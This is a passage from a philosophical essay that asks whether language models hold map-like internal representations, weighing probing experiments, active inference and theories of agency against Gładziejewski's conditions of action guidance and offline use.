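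The task also doesn't determine whether a model exploits a structure's match with the world or its match with patterns in text. Williams points out that even a model that only predicts text might use a structure that matches the world. Suppose a prompt seems to be written by someone who is bad at geography. A base model could start from the actual capitals and adjust its answer away from the truth to get the most likely text. It could also get the answer directly from patterns of word use. In both cases the model succeeds by predicting the text, and only an experiment on its internal structure could show which process it used.

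### Changing one match at a time

The experiment that Williams proposes relies on cases where the world and word use diverge. Writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria together with Lagos more often than with Abuja. An experimenter could adjust the activations at one layer so that their layout fits actual capitals better, for instance by placing Canberra in the same relation to Australia as Paris has to France. In a separate run, the adjustment would make the layout fit word use better, with Sydney in that position. If $S$ is the model's success, $m_{\text{world}}$ the match with actual capitals and $m_{\text{words}}$ the match with word use, the layer exploits the match with the world if

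$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_{\text{world}}} > \frac{\partial S}{\partial m_{\text{words}}},$$

where each change leaves the other match as it was. Loosening the exploited match should likewise do more harm than loosening the other one.

Training history determines how to measure $S$. For a base model, $S$ is the probability the model assigns to likely text across all relevant contexts. For a model trained on ratings, $S$ is how often its answers are true. A base model could still exploit the match between its internal structure and the world. For example, texts about embassies and parliaments may be easier to predict from a layout that has Canberra in the capital's position, even if Sydney comes up more often overall.

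Of the studies Williams discusses, the one by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), *More than Correlation*, comes closest to this experiment. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then changed the activations in small steps, either toward or away from the values at which the probe would give the city's true position, and had the model complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of".

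The model's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps toward the true positions and fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial information. They suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

Their own figures make that suggestion hard to accept. If a 50-point fall took accuracy to nearly zero, the model initially got only about half of the countries right and had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps it lacked something other than location, such as the link from a location to a country's name. Or perhaps the next word does not depend much on location as the probe measures it.

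The large fall could have another explanation, because steps away from the true position can change the activations much more than the same number of steps toward it. Suppose the probe is linear and the steps reduce its squared error, which is one of the methods that Chen and colleagues use. Each step then changes the error by roughly a fixed proportion. If a city starts 500 km from its true position and the proportion is 5%, 80 steps inward leave it about 8 km off, since $500 \times 0.95^{80} \approx 8$. The same number of steps outward puts it nearly 25,000 km off, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. Such distorted activations might ruin the model's predictions whatever they encode. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help to rule this out, but Chen and colleagues report a random comparison only for another test.

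In the other test, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Steps toward the true position steadily improved the classifier's accuracy, steps away reduced it, and random noise made no difference. When they pushed Tokyo toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the top answer. A map would be expected to have graded, directional effects like these. But the researchers built the classifier themselves, so the test shows that later layers preserve information about location and provides much less evidence about whether the model uses it to choose words.

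Williams thinks Chen and colleagues should have scored the answers by how probable they were as text, rather than by whether they were true, because GPT-Neo has had no training on human ratings. His other reservation is that they varied only how well the model's internal structure matched geography. Texts tend to mention neighboring places together, so moving a city toward its true position probably also improves the structure's match with word use, and the experiment can't show which improvement affected the answers.

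The study therefore covers about half of what Williams proposes, and in 2025 he still described comparing the two matches as future work. The other half could use a similar set-up. An experimenter could train a second probe to predict each city's position in a layout computed only from which place names occur together. They could then push the activations along each probe's directions by equal amounts, focusing on cities whose positions differ between the two layouts, and compare the effects with those of random pushes of the same length.

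## Whether producing text is action

Suppose a model does choose its words by an inner map of France. The map still guides action only if choosing words is a kind of action, and a skeptic could argue that it isn't:

1. A structure guides a system's actions only if the system uses it to intervene in its surroundings.
2. A text predictor only outputs probabilities.
3. Outputting probabilities is not intervening in one's surroundings.
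4. Therefore, no structure in a text predictor guides action.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. How plausible the premises are depends partly on what people use the model for. Suppose a model is given the text "Of Geneva and Lille, the city nearer to Lyon is" and assigns a probability of 95% to "Geneva", the right answer, and 5% to "Lille".

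### Scoring, sampling and conversing

People sometimes use a language model only to score text that someone else wrote. A program feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model gives each word, for example to measure how well it predicts news articles. If the author mistakenly wrote "Lille", the model's next input is "Lille", however little probability it gave the word. Pre-training works the same way. In both cases, the model's output doesn't affect its input, so premises 2 and 3 both seem true.

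The scores may still affect the world. For example, an email program might delete a message because its wording is improbable. But a thermometer also affects the world when somebody reads it and fetches a coat, and thermometers don't act, so intervening must take more than having effects. Perhaps the system also has to control what it does and act for some purpose.

When a model writes, the network outputs probabilities, and a procedure outside it uses them to draw a word and add it to the input. Whether premise 2 still holds depends on whether the system includes this procedure, since the network outputs words only in combination with it. If we counted only the network, the same reasoning would imply that brains don't produce action, because a brain outputs only nerve signals and muscles produce the movement. The procedure contains no information about France, so whatever the text gets right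 about Lyon is due to the network.

The output now changes the input as well. If the procedure draws "Lille", the model has to continue a text that contains a mistake, and it may wrongly add that Lille is a short drive from Lyon. A defender of premise 3 can reply that this text isn't part of the model's surroundings, so changing it doesn't count as intervening in them, just as people don't intervene in their surroundings when they talk themselves into something.

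That reply fails once someone else reads the text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Williams retells, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the connection and starts answering one islander with the sort of message the other would have sent.

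Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, since it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Their story also shows how a predictor can start to affect its surroundings without learning anything new. While the octopus only listens, its predictions affect no one. Once it answers, an islander who asks where to find coconuts may walk to a different beach and then report what she found there. A book of directions could also have led her to that beach, but it couldn't have responded to her report. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore hard to maintain for the octopus once it answers, and much the same is true for a chatbot.

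### Predictions that come true by themselves

In active inference, a system acts so that incoming signals match its predictions. Sampling looks like an extreme case, because the model's next input is a word drawn from its own prediction. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models are an unusual kind of active inference agent, and they call every token in a conversation a "micro-action". In the theory's terms, a model's outputs are action states, which are part of the statistical boundary (Markov blanket) between a system's inside and the world. The online essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* similarly treats GPT and parts of the human brain as generative models, and holds that the brain's core function is to minimise prediction error.

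Gładziejewski suggests that a brain could use a prediction the way people use a cross on a map to mark where they want to go, rather than where they are. The 95% for "Geneva" can be used either way. It is a forecast of what the author wrote if the model is scoring someone else's text, but it determines how often "Geneva" appears if the model is writing.

So far this supports Kulveit and colleagues, but action guidance also requires that the system does better the more closely its inner structure matches the target. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that word $x$ comes next in the incoming text, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The model's average surprisal is

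$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x).$$

A second model, whose inner map swaps Geneva and Lille, gives "Geneva" 5% and "Lille" 95%. If 95% of human authors write "Geneva", the accurate model above has an average surprisal of 0.20 on their text, using natural logarithms, and the inaccurate model has 2.85. When each model generates its own text, $p$ equals $q$ and both average 0.20, because the inaccurate model usually writes "Lille", as it predicts.

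A bad map of France therefore doesn't increase a model's prediction error on its own text. The average surprisal of that text measures only the model's uncertainty, and it would be zero for a model that repeated one word with complete confidence. Organisms differ because, on the theory that Gładziejewski uses, they have high-level expectations of staying in the states in which they can live, so a starving animal can't satisfy its expectation of being fed by predicting that it will be hungry.

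Training on human ratings complicates the comparison, because it changes what the probabilities mean. One common method adjusts a model to earn high ratings but penalises it for straying from the base model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the answer's rating and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

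If the base model gives each city 50%, the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model gives "Geneva" 88%. This probability combines a forecast of what authors write with what raters prefer, so it is no longer just a forecast.

*Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes active inference agents in similar terms. These agents encode their preferences as probability distributions and choose actions by supposing that they have achieved their goals and asking which actions most probably led there. A model trained on ratings does something comparable when it produces the words that a highly rated answer would probably contain. But the model learned the raters' preferences before the conversation began, and it produces the same kind of answer whether or not its answers achieve anything now.

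*refinement of active inference agency ontology* gives a stricter test. In standard active inference, a system chooses between courses of action by their expected free energy, which roughly measures how far the likely outcomes differ from the preferred ones and how much uncertainty they leave. The system therefore needs a model of what each course of action would lead to. Sampling words by their probability doesn't require such a model, although a network could predict consequences before assigning the probabilities.

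### The passive AI objection

Karl Friston, the theory's main architect, doubts that language models fit it. He, Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr and others explain why in *Generating Meaning*, which circulated before its publication in 2024. According to Kulveit and colleagues, *Generating Meaning* accepts that organisms and generative AI both rely on generative models, but argues that organisms acquire theirs by acting with a purpose and predicting what will happen, which grounds their knowledge in experience and gives them a sense that things matter.

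Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) restate the objection in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. Current models learn almost entirely from material people have produced. They can't choose what to read or ignore, can't direct their own learning and have no intentions. An animal, by contrast, typically moves before it senses, if only by shifting its eyes, and even simple animals can tell the effects of their own movements from other events.

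Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They compare training to perception, so a model's outputs have to enter later training text before the model can perceive their effects. This can happen when people post the outputs online, carry out plans that a model suggested, feed the outputs to other software, or come to think differently because of them. But in 2023 developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the old model mostly didn't reach the new one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe the loop from action to perception as open, and see web search and the use of examples in a prompt as minimal ways of closing it.

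They expected the loop to tighten as developers trained new models on published outputs, on records of conversations, or continuously on users' responses. Successive models would also have to be similar enough to count as the same agent. If all this happened, they predicted that models would acquire a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

For pre-training, that prediction is doubtful. Each training step makes a given piece of text more probable, but it does not favor an earlier model for having made that text easy to predict. Suppose a chatbot fills the web with the claim that Lille is near Lyon. The claim will be easier for the next model to predict, but training did not favor writing it for that reason. Training by reward can favor outputs for their later effects, but it then favors whatever earns the reward, which may have little to do with accurate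 prediction.

The objection from passive learning is also weaker than it looks, because how a system acquired a structure is a separate question from what the structure does for it now. Tourists, for example, find their way around cities with maps that other people drew. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open that, with enough varied data, a system might develop effective internal representations without having acted, though they suspect it would remain confined to what people already know.

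They also don't think that a system needs a body to learn interactively. They give the example of a digital sports coach that uses athletes' performance to learn which advice helps them. Such a coach could give all its advice in writing.

The objection that nothing matters to a language model is harder to answer. In an ordinary deployment, the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. If a model sends a user to Lille and she misses a meeting in Geneva, the model doesn't weaken as a starving animal does, and it will probably give the next user the same advice. It might even have given a high probability to her reply, "You sent me to the wrong city", but predicting her complaint accurately doesn't improve the advice.

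Companies withdraw models that customers dislike, so something like a model's survival can depend on whether customers find its answers useful or pleasant. But a model can be useful without predicting what its users will type. An organism is different, because keeping prediction error low is supposed to be a way for it to stay alive.

An artificial system might have its own standard of success without being alive. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could supply one, so that information would mean something to the system and not only to its users. The paper also considers the objection that a model of autonomy need not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. This dispute applies to ordinary language models only if they select words by minimising expected free energy, and nothing about sampling shows that they do.

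Ordinary language models therefore don't qualify under the active inference reading. Although sampling lets a model's outputs change its later inputs, a better internal map doesn't make the model's own text less surprising to it, and less surprising text doesn't help the model continue to exist.

### Consulting a map at home

People also use maps without intervening in anything. Gładziejewski imagines sitting in an apartment in a European city and using a map of Tokyo to work out how far apart the districts are and where the important buildings stand. The map guides cognitive actions. If these count as actions, premise 1 is false, and it no longer matters whether outputting probabilities changes anything outside the system.

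This applies even to a model that only scores text. Imagine an old letter whose author was in Lyon, had to choose between Geneva and Lille, and "took the train to the nearer one," followed by a name that water has made illegible. A reader with a map will guess "Geneva". The map guides the guess even though the guess can't change what the author wrote, and a map with the two cities swapped would have led to a worse guess. A base model that used an inner map to predict the missing name would be doing much the same thing.

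Perhaps, though, the model is more like the map than its reader. A person who asks a chatbot for a distance performs a cognitive action, and the chatbot may only be what that person consults. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein mention a related view of language models as libraries rather than speakers.

If the model has an inner map, the comparison leaves out the part of the network that uses it. A person who consults a paper map works out the distance from the layout, but a person who asks a chatbot sees only the answer, roughly as if they had asked a librarian who went and checked an atlas. Some later part of the network must have used the layout to produce that answer. That part would be the layout's consumer, as the steering wheel is the consumer of the groove in the toy car.

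An experimenter could look for such a consumer by editing the model's code for Lyon to give the city the position of Amiens, in northern France. If the model uses an inner map to answer questions about distance, its answers should now put Lille nearer to Lyon than Geneva is. It should also make other errors about Lyon that anyone could predict from a real map, while its answers about other pairs of cities stay the same. If it stores each comparison separately, the edit shouldn't produce this pattern of errors.

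Unlike the chatbot, the person at home with the map of Tokyo also travels. People learn what distances amount to by covering them, and Gładziejewski notes that studying the map could prepare its reader for a future visit. One could argue that reading a map at home counts as guidance only because the reader also makes journeys, and that a system that never travels lacks that part of the practice.

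A defender might point to maps of places that nobody can visit. Historians use plans of ancient Carthage to judge how far the harbor was from the walls, and their judgments can be right or wrong even though the city is gone. So a map can guide judgments about a target that its users can't travel to. The example doesn't fully answer the objection, because historians have walked through other cities.

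A better comparison is with a taxi dispatcher who directs drivers by radio and never leaves the office. The dispatcher's knowledge of the streets guides the directions, and the directions succeed if the drivers arrive. Similarly, a chatbot's directions to a traveler depend just as much on a good map even though somebody else does the driving. This answer works only when somebody acts on the output, so it doesn't apply to a base model that assigns probabilities to the text of old newspapers.

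Williams (2025) offers a reply based on his view that training sets a model's task. On that view, a model that handles only text can have the task of giving true answers about places it never visits, and its internal map of those places can then explain its success. He treats this as a possibility that experiments have yet to confirm, and it covers a model's successes only where the training rewarded truth.

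The defender can also deny that action guidance requires travel. Travelers can find out that a map is wrong, while people who stay at home may never do so, but this is a difference in their ability to detect errors, which Gładziejewski lists as a separate condition. Requiring travel for action guidance as well as for error detection sets a stricter standard for action guidance than his own examples do.

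This reply seems the strongest, although it limits what a defender can claim, because the cognitive action reading concerns only a model's judgments. Pezzulo and colleagues ask whether a book about carpentry enables an AI to know how to make a chair. A model might judge correctly which joint would hold a leg in place and still be unable to make the joint.

On this reading, the condition concerns a text predictor's judgments rather than its production of text. A structure meets the condition if the predictor uses it to reach its judgments and reaches better ones the more closely the structure matches its target. The Othello network comes close, since editing its internal board changes which moves it treats as legal, and the changes follow the rules of the game. We need better evidence that general-purpose models use their maps of countries and cities before we can say whether those maps meet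 the condition.

### Whether action needs an agent

One might object that this counts too much as action, and that only an agent can act. On the most demanding version of this view, an action has to come from desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether ChatGPT has such states into whether language models have robust internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first question and consider the second still open.

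Goldstein and Levinstein think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting goals best explains them. Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to Geneva, and the model recommends the train. If it recommends a slower bus when the user rewords the request, it is hard to credit it with the goal of getting the user there quickly. If it keeps finding the quickest route when the wording, the timetable and the user's objections change, a goal becomes a better explanation. In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein found the behavior of then-current models in games suggestive of rich plans of action, but not decisive.

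Even a clear answer would be of limited use here, because Gładziejewski defines action without reference to intentions. He does this to keep his account of representation in brains from being circular, and a defender of language models can ask that action be defined the same way for them.

Other philosophers have described less demanding forms of agency. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their outputs, meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. A base model doesn't obviously qualify by that standard, because pre-training never rewards it for the effects of its outputs. A model trained with rewards for whole answers is a stronger candidate, because each word it writes affects what it can write next and how much reward the answer receives.

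Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency as a profile across several dimensions rather than a yes-or-no property. Systems can be more or less goal-directed and autonomous, and they differ in how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan and whether they act for reasons. A chatbot that consistently tries to give correct directions might rank fairly high on goal-directedness but would rank low on direct impact, because a person has to carry the directions out. On this account, it would be odd to say simply that producing text is or isn't action.

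Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, deny that language models are autonomous agents. They start from theories that tie agency to living bodies and ask whether a system produces and maintains itself, generates its own norms, and is the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. A chatbot does poorly on all three criteria. Its conversations don't keep its hardware running, developers choose what to train it for, and it usually waits for someone to write to it.

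Action guidance is a much weaker requirement than the kind of agency Barandiaran and Almendros have in mind. They may well be right about autonomy, but a model's inner structures could still guide what it does. The toy car's groove guides it through the bends, even though the car doesn't maintain itself or set its own goals and somebody has to put it on the track.

The cognitive action reading therefore seems to be the right one for this condition. It follows Gładziejewski's own account of what maps do, is not circular, and does not require an autonomous agent. On this reading, premise 1 is false, so the negative argument fails even if the other premises are true.

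If judging and guessing count as action, the action-guidance condition excludes fewer structures. Almost any structure whose match with the world helps a system answer correctly will then guide action. A map of Europe inside a language model could meet the condition even if it only turned each question directly into an answer. The difference between such a map and an elaborate thermostat must then come mostly from the requirement that the system can also use the map offline.

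## What it is to use a structure offline

The offline condition is meant to distinguish a thermostat, which responds only to the temperature it is registering now, from a person with a map, who can also work out a route through streets they aren't in.

A captain steering for a lighthouse needs no map while the light is in view, because the captain can use it to correct the ship's course at every moment. In fog, the captain has to steer by something else. In 1991, the philosopher John Haugeland tied representation to cases like the one in fog. As Gładziejewski reports his view, a representation can do its job even when its target is not "reliably present and manifest" to the system. Gładziejewski cites work by Rick Grush from 1997 and by Andy Clark and Grush from 1999 for the requirement that a truly representational system must be able to guide its actions in such cases.

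### An emulator at work

Grush's theory of emulators shows how a structure could meet the requirement. An emulator is an inner model of the body, or of the body and its surroundings, whose activity changes as the body's state does. Researchers on motor control call a similar device a forward model. One reason to have such a model, Facchin explains in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, is that the signals a moving body sends back are noisy and arrive late.

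Suppose someone reaches for a cup 30 cm away, and signals about the hand's position take 0.1 seconds to arrive. The process goes roughly like this:

1. An inverse model turns the goal into a command to the muscles, which move the hand at 60 cm per second.
2. The emulator receives a copy of the command.
3. From the copy, the emulator calculates where the hand should be by now: 6 cm along after 0.1 seconds, 12 cm after 0.2 seconds, and so on.
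4. The brain stops the hand after half a second, when the emulator's estimate reaches 30 cm.

At that moment the latest signals still put the hand at 24 cm. If the brain waited for a signal that the hand was at 30 cm, the hand would already be at 36 cm and would have knocked the cup over.

The late signals are still useful for correcting the emulator. Let $\hat{x}$ be the position that the emulator predicted for some moment, and $y$ the position that the senses later report for the same moment. The corrected estimate is

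$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K(y-\hat{x}), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the expected squared error of the prediction and $R$ that of the report. This is a simple case of Kalman filtering, the method in Grush's theory. If prediction and report are equally reliable, $K$ is one half. So if the emulator had put the hand at 12 cm and the senses report 10 cm, the emulator settles on 11 cm, and it moves its estimate of the hand's present position back by 1 cm as well.

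Grush holds that emulators can also run offline, and he uses this to explain imagery, planning and counterfactual reasoning. If commands go to the emulator but not to the muscles, the emulator calculates where the hand would be, and no reports come back to correct it, so $K$ in the formula is 0. Someone could use such runs to compare reaching round the left of a vase with reaching round the right, and choose before moving.

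Predictive coding theory, as Facchin describes it, simplifies this arrangement by doing without a separate inverse model. One generative model predicts the signals that the desired movement would produce, and active inference then produces the movement that fulfills the prediction.

### Partial and complete detachment

Gładziejewski distinguishes two grades of offline use, partial and complete detachment. His example of partial detachment is finding one's way through an unfamiliar city with a GPS map. In such use, the map rather than the streets controls the traveler's decisions about where to turn. It also lets the traveler prepare for turns and obstacles that aren't yet in sight, if only a few seconds ahead. The detachment is partial because the traveler is in the city all along and corrects any decision that doesn't fit what is in view. In complete detachment, the user has no ongoing interaction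 with the target, as with the map of Tokyo in the European apartment.

An emulator can meet both grades of offline use. When a person reaches for something, the emulator runs a tenth of a second ahead of sensory feedback, which keeps correcting it. When the person only imagines reaching, it runs without any correction.

The companion paper defines two similar grades in terms of causal connections. A structure is weakly decouplable if it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer is causally connected to the target. It is strongly decouplable if it can guide action while the whole system has no causal connection to the target. The S-shaped groove in the toy car is weakly decouplable, since nothing connects the track to the groove or to the steering wheel. It is not strongly decouplable, because it helps only while the car is on the track.

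To illustrate strong decouplability, Gładziejewski imagines a car that carries a miniature of itself and a miniature track. Before setting off, the car tries differently shaped grooves in the miniature car, finds the one that gets it through the miniature track, and makes a large copy of that groove for the real drive. He treats weak decouplability as the minimum for a representational mechanism, so a system doesn't have to plan in this way to qualify.

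The two pairs of definitions don't quite match. The toy car's groove is weakly decouplable, but it is never used to look ahead, because the rudder is always at the point that corresponds to the bend the car is in. Travelers with a GPS map do look ahead, but they also watch the street, so they are in causal contact with the map's target. The mismatch matters for the objections to the offline condition, because several counterexamples fit the causal definition without having both marks of partial detachment.

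### Imagery, possible actions and dreams

If predictive coding theory is right, the brain's generative models are at least partially detached, since they predict sensory input before it arrives. Gładziejewski also gives some reasons to think they can work completely detached.

Brain areas that normally serve perception and movement become active when people imagine things or use concepts. Some researchers model thinking as a simulation of causes and effects, which can include combinations the thinker has never perceived. Gładziejewski combines these ideas and suggests that a generative model may start a simulation at its more abstract levels, which then activates the lower levels much as perception would.

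Friston, Anil Seth and others have proposed that generative models encode how sensory signals, and their reliability, would change under actions the organism hasn't taken. The organism could sample these possible signals and choose the action it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Hobson and Friston make a related suggestion that when we dream in REM sleep, the brain simulates scenes without correction from the senses and uses them to simplify its model, for instance by removing redundant parameters. The simpler model would then work more efficiently during the day.

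Gładziejewski calls this part of his case speculative. Predictive coding is a theory of perception and action, and it is an open question whether it extends to wholly offline thought, though he thinks the chances are relatively high.

The evidence is uneven. An organism that samples possible actions is usually facing the scene it is exploring, so the process seems only partly detached. Dreaming cuts the model off from the senses, but Hobson and Friston propose that it improves the model, which is closer to revising the model than using it. Imagery is the most promising case when it helps someone decide something, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door. Even then, activity in visual areas doesn't show that the decision depends on that activity.

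Studies of rats fill part of this gap. Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout, who discuss decoupling in predictive processing, cite Edward Tolman's finding that rats trained on a roundabout route to a goal switched at once to a more direct path when the familiar route was blocked. They also cite later recordings from place cells, which normally fire when a rat is at a particular spot. These cells can also fire when the rat is elsewhere, during rest and sleep and at points where it has to choose a path. Tolman's rats used spatial knowledge that they could not have got from any current signal from the goal, and the recordings suggest what kind of structure might carry that knowledge.

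### What offline use is not

The absence of a target is neither sufficient nor necessary for offline use. An automatic door stays shut when nobody is there, but its current input still controls it, because its sensor is registering an empty doorway. When people imagine reaching for a cup, their arm, the target, is present, but it doesn't influence what the emulator calculates.

A structure can also be active without a stimulus and guide nothing, as when a satnav in a shop window runs through a demonstration route all night. To count as offline use, such activity would have to affect what some consumer does, either at the time or later.

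Content about what isn't actual can also mislead us about whether a structure is used offline. Facchin reads Gładziejewski as arguing, in part, that generative models must be decoupled from future events because nothing can be in causal contact with what hasn't happened yet. That makes the condition too easy to meet. A falling barometer would meet it, because it is a sign of tomorrow's storm and the storm can't affect it yet, but today's air pressure controls the needle throughout. The map of Tokyo shows an actual city, yet someone in Europe can use it while completely detached from that city.

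Delay is the easiest of these to confuse with offline use. Facchin discusses a strip of litmus paper that is dipped into a liquid, taken out, and keeps its color when the liquid is then diluted. A reviewer suggested to him that the strip had become a decoupled detector of the liquid's past acidity, while Facchin thinks it wrongly indicates the present acidity. On either description, the strip only preserves the effect of an earlier contact.

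An emulator does more than preserve an earlier input. If a system merely responds late, its action depends on what it received $d$ moments ago, $a_t = f(x_{t-d})$. An emulator's state changes by a rule of its own,

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = g(\hat{x}_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the command it is trying out. From one and the same last report, it can therefore reach many different states, one for each series of commands. Delay is probably the hardest alternative to rule out in a language model, which always has a prompt and might settle on a word well before writing it.

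### Offline control without a map

Gładziejewski grants Chemero's objection that offline control doesn't require representation. A robot developed by Harvey, Husbands and Cliff illustrates how such control might work, though Facchin uses it to make a different argument. The robot had to follow a moving target by sight. When no target was in view, it turned on the spot until it found one. A unit in its network started the turning without any external trigger, by feeding its own noisy output back into itself until the activity built up enough to make the robot turn.

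The robot also shows why it helps to require all four properties of maps together, as Gładziejewski does. It acts offline, but it turns on the spot wherever the target is, so it doesn't seem to rely on any resemblance between the unit and the target's position. Evidence that a structure is active offline therefore does little to show that it works as a map, unless the same structure also has a similarity to its target that the system exploits.

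This reply works only if simple detectors don't also have all four properties. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue in *Structural representations* that structural representations are distinct from mere detectors, but philosophers disagree widely about this. Facchin says in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that virtually every claim about structural representations has had a defender, including the claim that they differ from indicators (another name for detectors) and the claim that they don't.

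Nirshberg and Shapiro think the difference between structural representations and detectors is one of degree. They imagine a series of spring scales. One spring stretches by a centimetre for each gram of weight, the next for every two grams, and so on, up to a spring that stretches only when the load reaches 100 kg. The first resembles weight structurally, as a detailed map resembles a city. The last is in effect a switch that detects heavy loads. Since each step only makes the resemblance coarser, it is hard to say where structural representations stop and detectors begin.

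The springs example concerns similarity, and Facchin extends the argument to offline use. His simplest examples are DidaBots, small robots that gather cubes into clusters. They have sensors only at their sides and turn away from any cube they detect. A robot can't detect a cube straight ahead, so it pushes the cube until it detects another at its side. Then it turns away, leaving the first cube near the second. While the robot is pushing, its sensors aren't in contact with any cube, and Facchin concludes that decoupled detectors guide the pushing. But the robot is much like the automatic door. It keeps going because its sensors register nothing at its sides, and no part of it stands in for the cube in front.

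A robot that Bovet designed is harder to dismiss. Its network compares the current state of each sense with the state predicted by the rest of the system, and the differences drive its motors. It learned to use a touch cue to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, starting each run with no causal contact with the reward. According to Facchin, its detectors meet all four conditions. He recognizes that one could simply accept that such a robot uses representations, so he then describes something that few people would say uses them.

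A smoke alarm is on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy fumes. The fumes stay near the floor, where the alarm can't detect them, and linger after the fire is out. To keep the alarm ringing until they clear, an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge and slowly releases it. A longer fire produces more fumes and also leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the charge can run down as the fumes clear. A timer silences the alarm after a while unless a heat-sensitive strip shows that there was a fire.

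Facchin concludes that the capacitor meets all four conditions, although it is only a kind of battery. Its charge corresponds to the amount of fumes, and the alarm rings for the right length of time only if the charge matches that amount. The alarm has no contact with the fumes, and the timer corrects false alarms.

Defenders can reply that offline use has to be proactive and come from within the system, a requirement Facchin finds in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's work. He objects that this changes the definition, which mentioned only causal connections. He is right about the companion paper, but in *Predictive coding and representationalism* Gładziejewski already made anticipation a mark of partial detachment. The capacitor doesn't anticipate anything, since it runs down only as the fumes clear and can't simulate a fire that hasn't happened to find out how long the alarm would have to ring.

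The stricter reading therefore seems better, although it also excludes the toy car's groove, Gładziejewski's example of weak decouplability. Defenders could accept this, since the groove can still illustrate action guidance.

### Whether there is a map to use

Facchin has another objection, which would apply even if generative models clearly worked offline. Gładziejewski treats a generative model as a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by lines that show which depends on which. The pattern of lines is supposed to match the pattern of causes in the world. But such a network is a mathematical object, and Facchin points out that a representation has to be physical, like a sheet of paper or a pattern of brain activity, because otherwise it couldn't affect what anyone does. So the resemblance Gładziejewski describes belongs to something that can't guide action, and he hasn't shown that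 the brain has a matching structure.

One reply is that neuroscientists have matched some of these networks to the layout of the cortex, so the cortex might inherit the networks' resemblance to the world. Facchin answers that the matched networks describe how messages pass between brain areas and have no target in the outside world to resemble.

On his own account, a generative model is a practical mastery of how movements change what the senses receive, such as how an object's image on the retina grows as one approaches it. Dolega, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, describes a milder disagreement within the field. Conservative readers find genuine representations throughout the predictive machinery, while more radical readers hold that not every part of it is a genuine representation.

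Facchin identifies a gap in the evidence about brains that is easier to close for artificial networks. Their activations are physical states of a machine, which researchers can record and change, as they did with the Othello network's encoding of the board. If the relations among these states match a target and the network's success depends on the match, it doesn't matter that one can also describe the states as a graph.

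### Degrees of offline use

Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout propose that the properties of representations come in degrees. A structure can preserve more or fewer of its target's relations, and it can distinguish more or fewer states, as the springs do. A structure is used more offline the more its activity has internal rather than external causes. In predictive coding theory, the brain can regulate this by giving prediction errors more or less weight. The emulator's $K$ has a similar role. When $K$ is 1, the emulator adopts each report, and when $K$ is 0, it relies entirely on its own calculation.

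Rutar and colleagues argue that success depends on setting this weight to suit the situation. Someone crossing a busy road needs the senses to correct their expectations quickly, whereas someone planning tomorrow's walk does better to ignore the traffic outside. They also link poor regulation of the weight to hallucinations under psychedelic drugs and to echopraxia, the involuntary copying of other people's movements.

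This proposal fits Gładziejewski's method, which requires only that a structure work enough like a map. It also makes Nirshberg and Shapiro's conclusion less threatening, because differences of degree can matter. For example, a grocer can weigh potatoes with the first spring but not with the last. However, a high degree of offline use takes more than ignoring the senses. A driver who falls asleep stops responding to the road but isn't using a map to steer.

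A better measure is how long a system stays accurate after its input stops. Suppose an emulator assumes that the arm moves at 60 cm per second when it actually moves at 54. With regular input, the error stays small. Without it, the error is 0.6 cm after a tenth of a second and 3 cm after half a second. The longer a system works offline, the more its success depends on how well its internal structure matches the target, so cutting off the input also tests whether the system exploits the match.

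## What a language model's current input is

To tell whether a system uses a structure offline, we have to know what its current input is. When someone reaches for a cup, the input is the signals coming back from the hand. With a language model it is less obvious. Suppose a user asks a model how to walk from the Louvre to Notre-Dame. The relevant input could be the streets of Paris, which the question is about, or it could be the words of the question. Either answer leads to trouble:

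- If the input is whatever the text is about, a model that handles only text has no direct contact with it. Every use of an inner structure is then decoupled, and the model meets the offline condition as cheaply as a printed atlas does.
- If the input is the prompt, the network computes every activation from it. No use is then decoupled, and no language model could meet the condition, whatever it contained.

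The offline condition can't separate a map from an elaborate thermostat if every model meets it or none can.

### If the input is Paris

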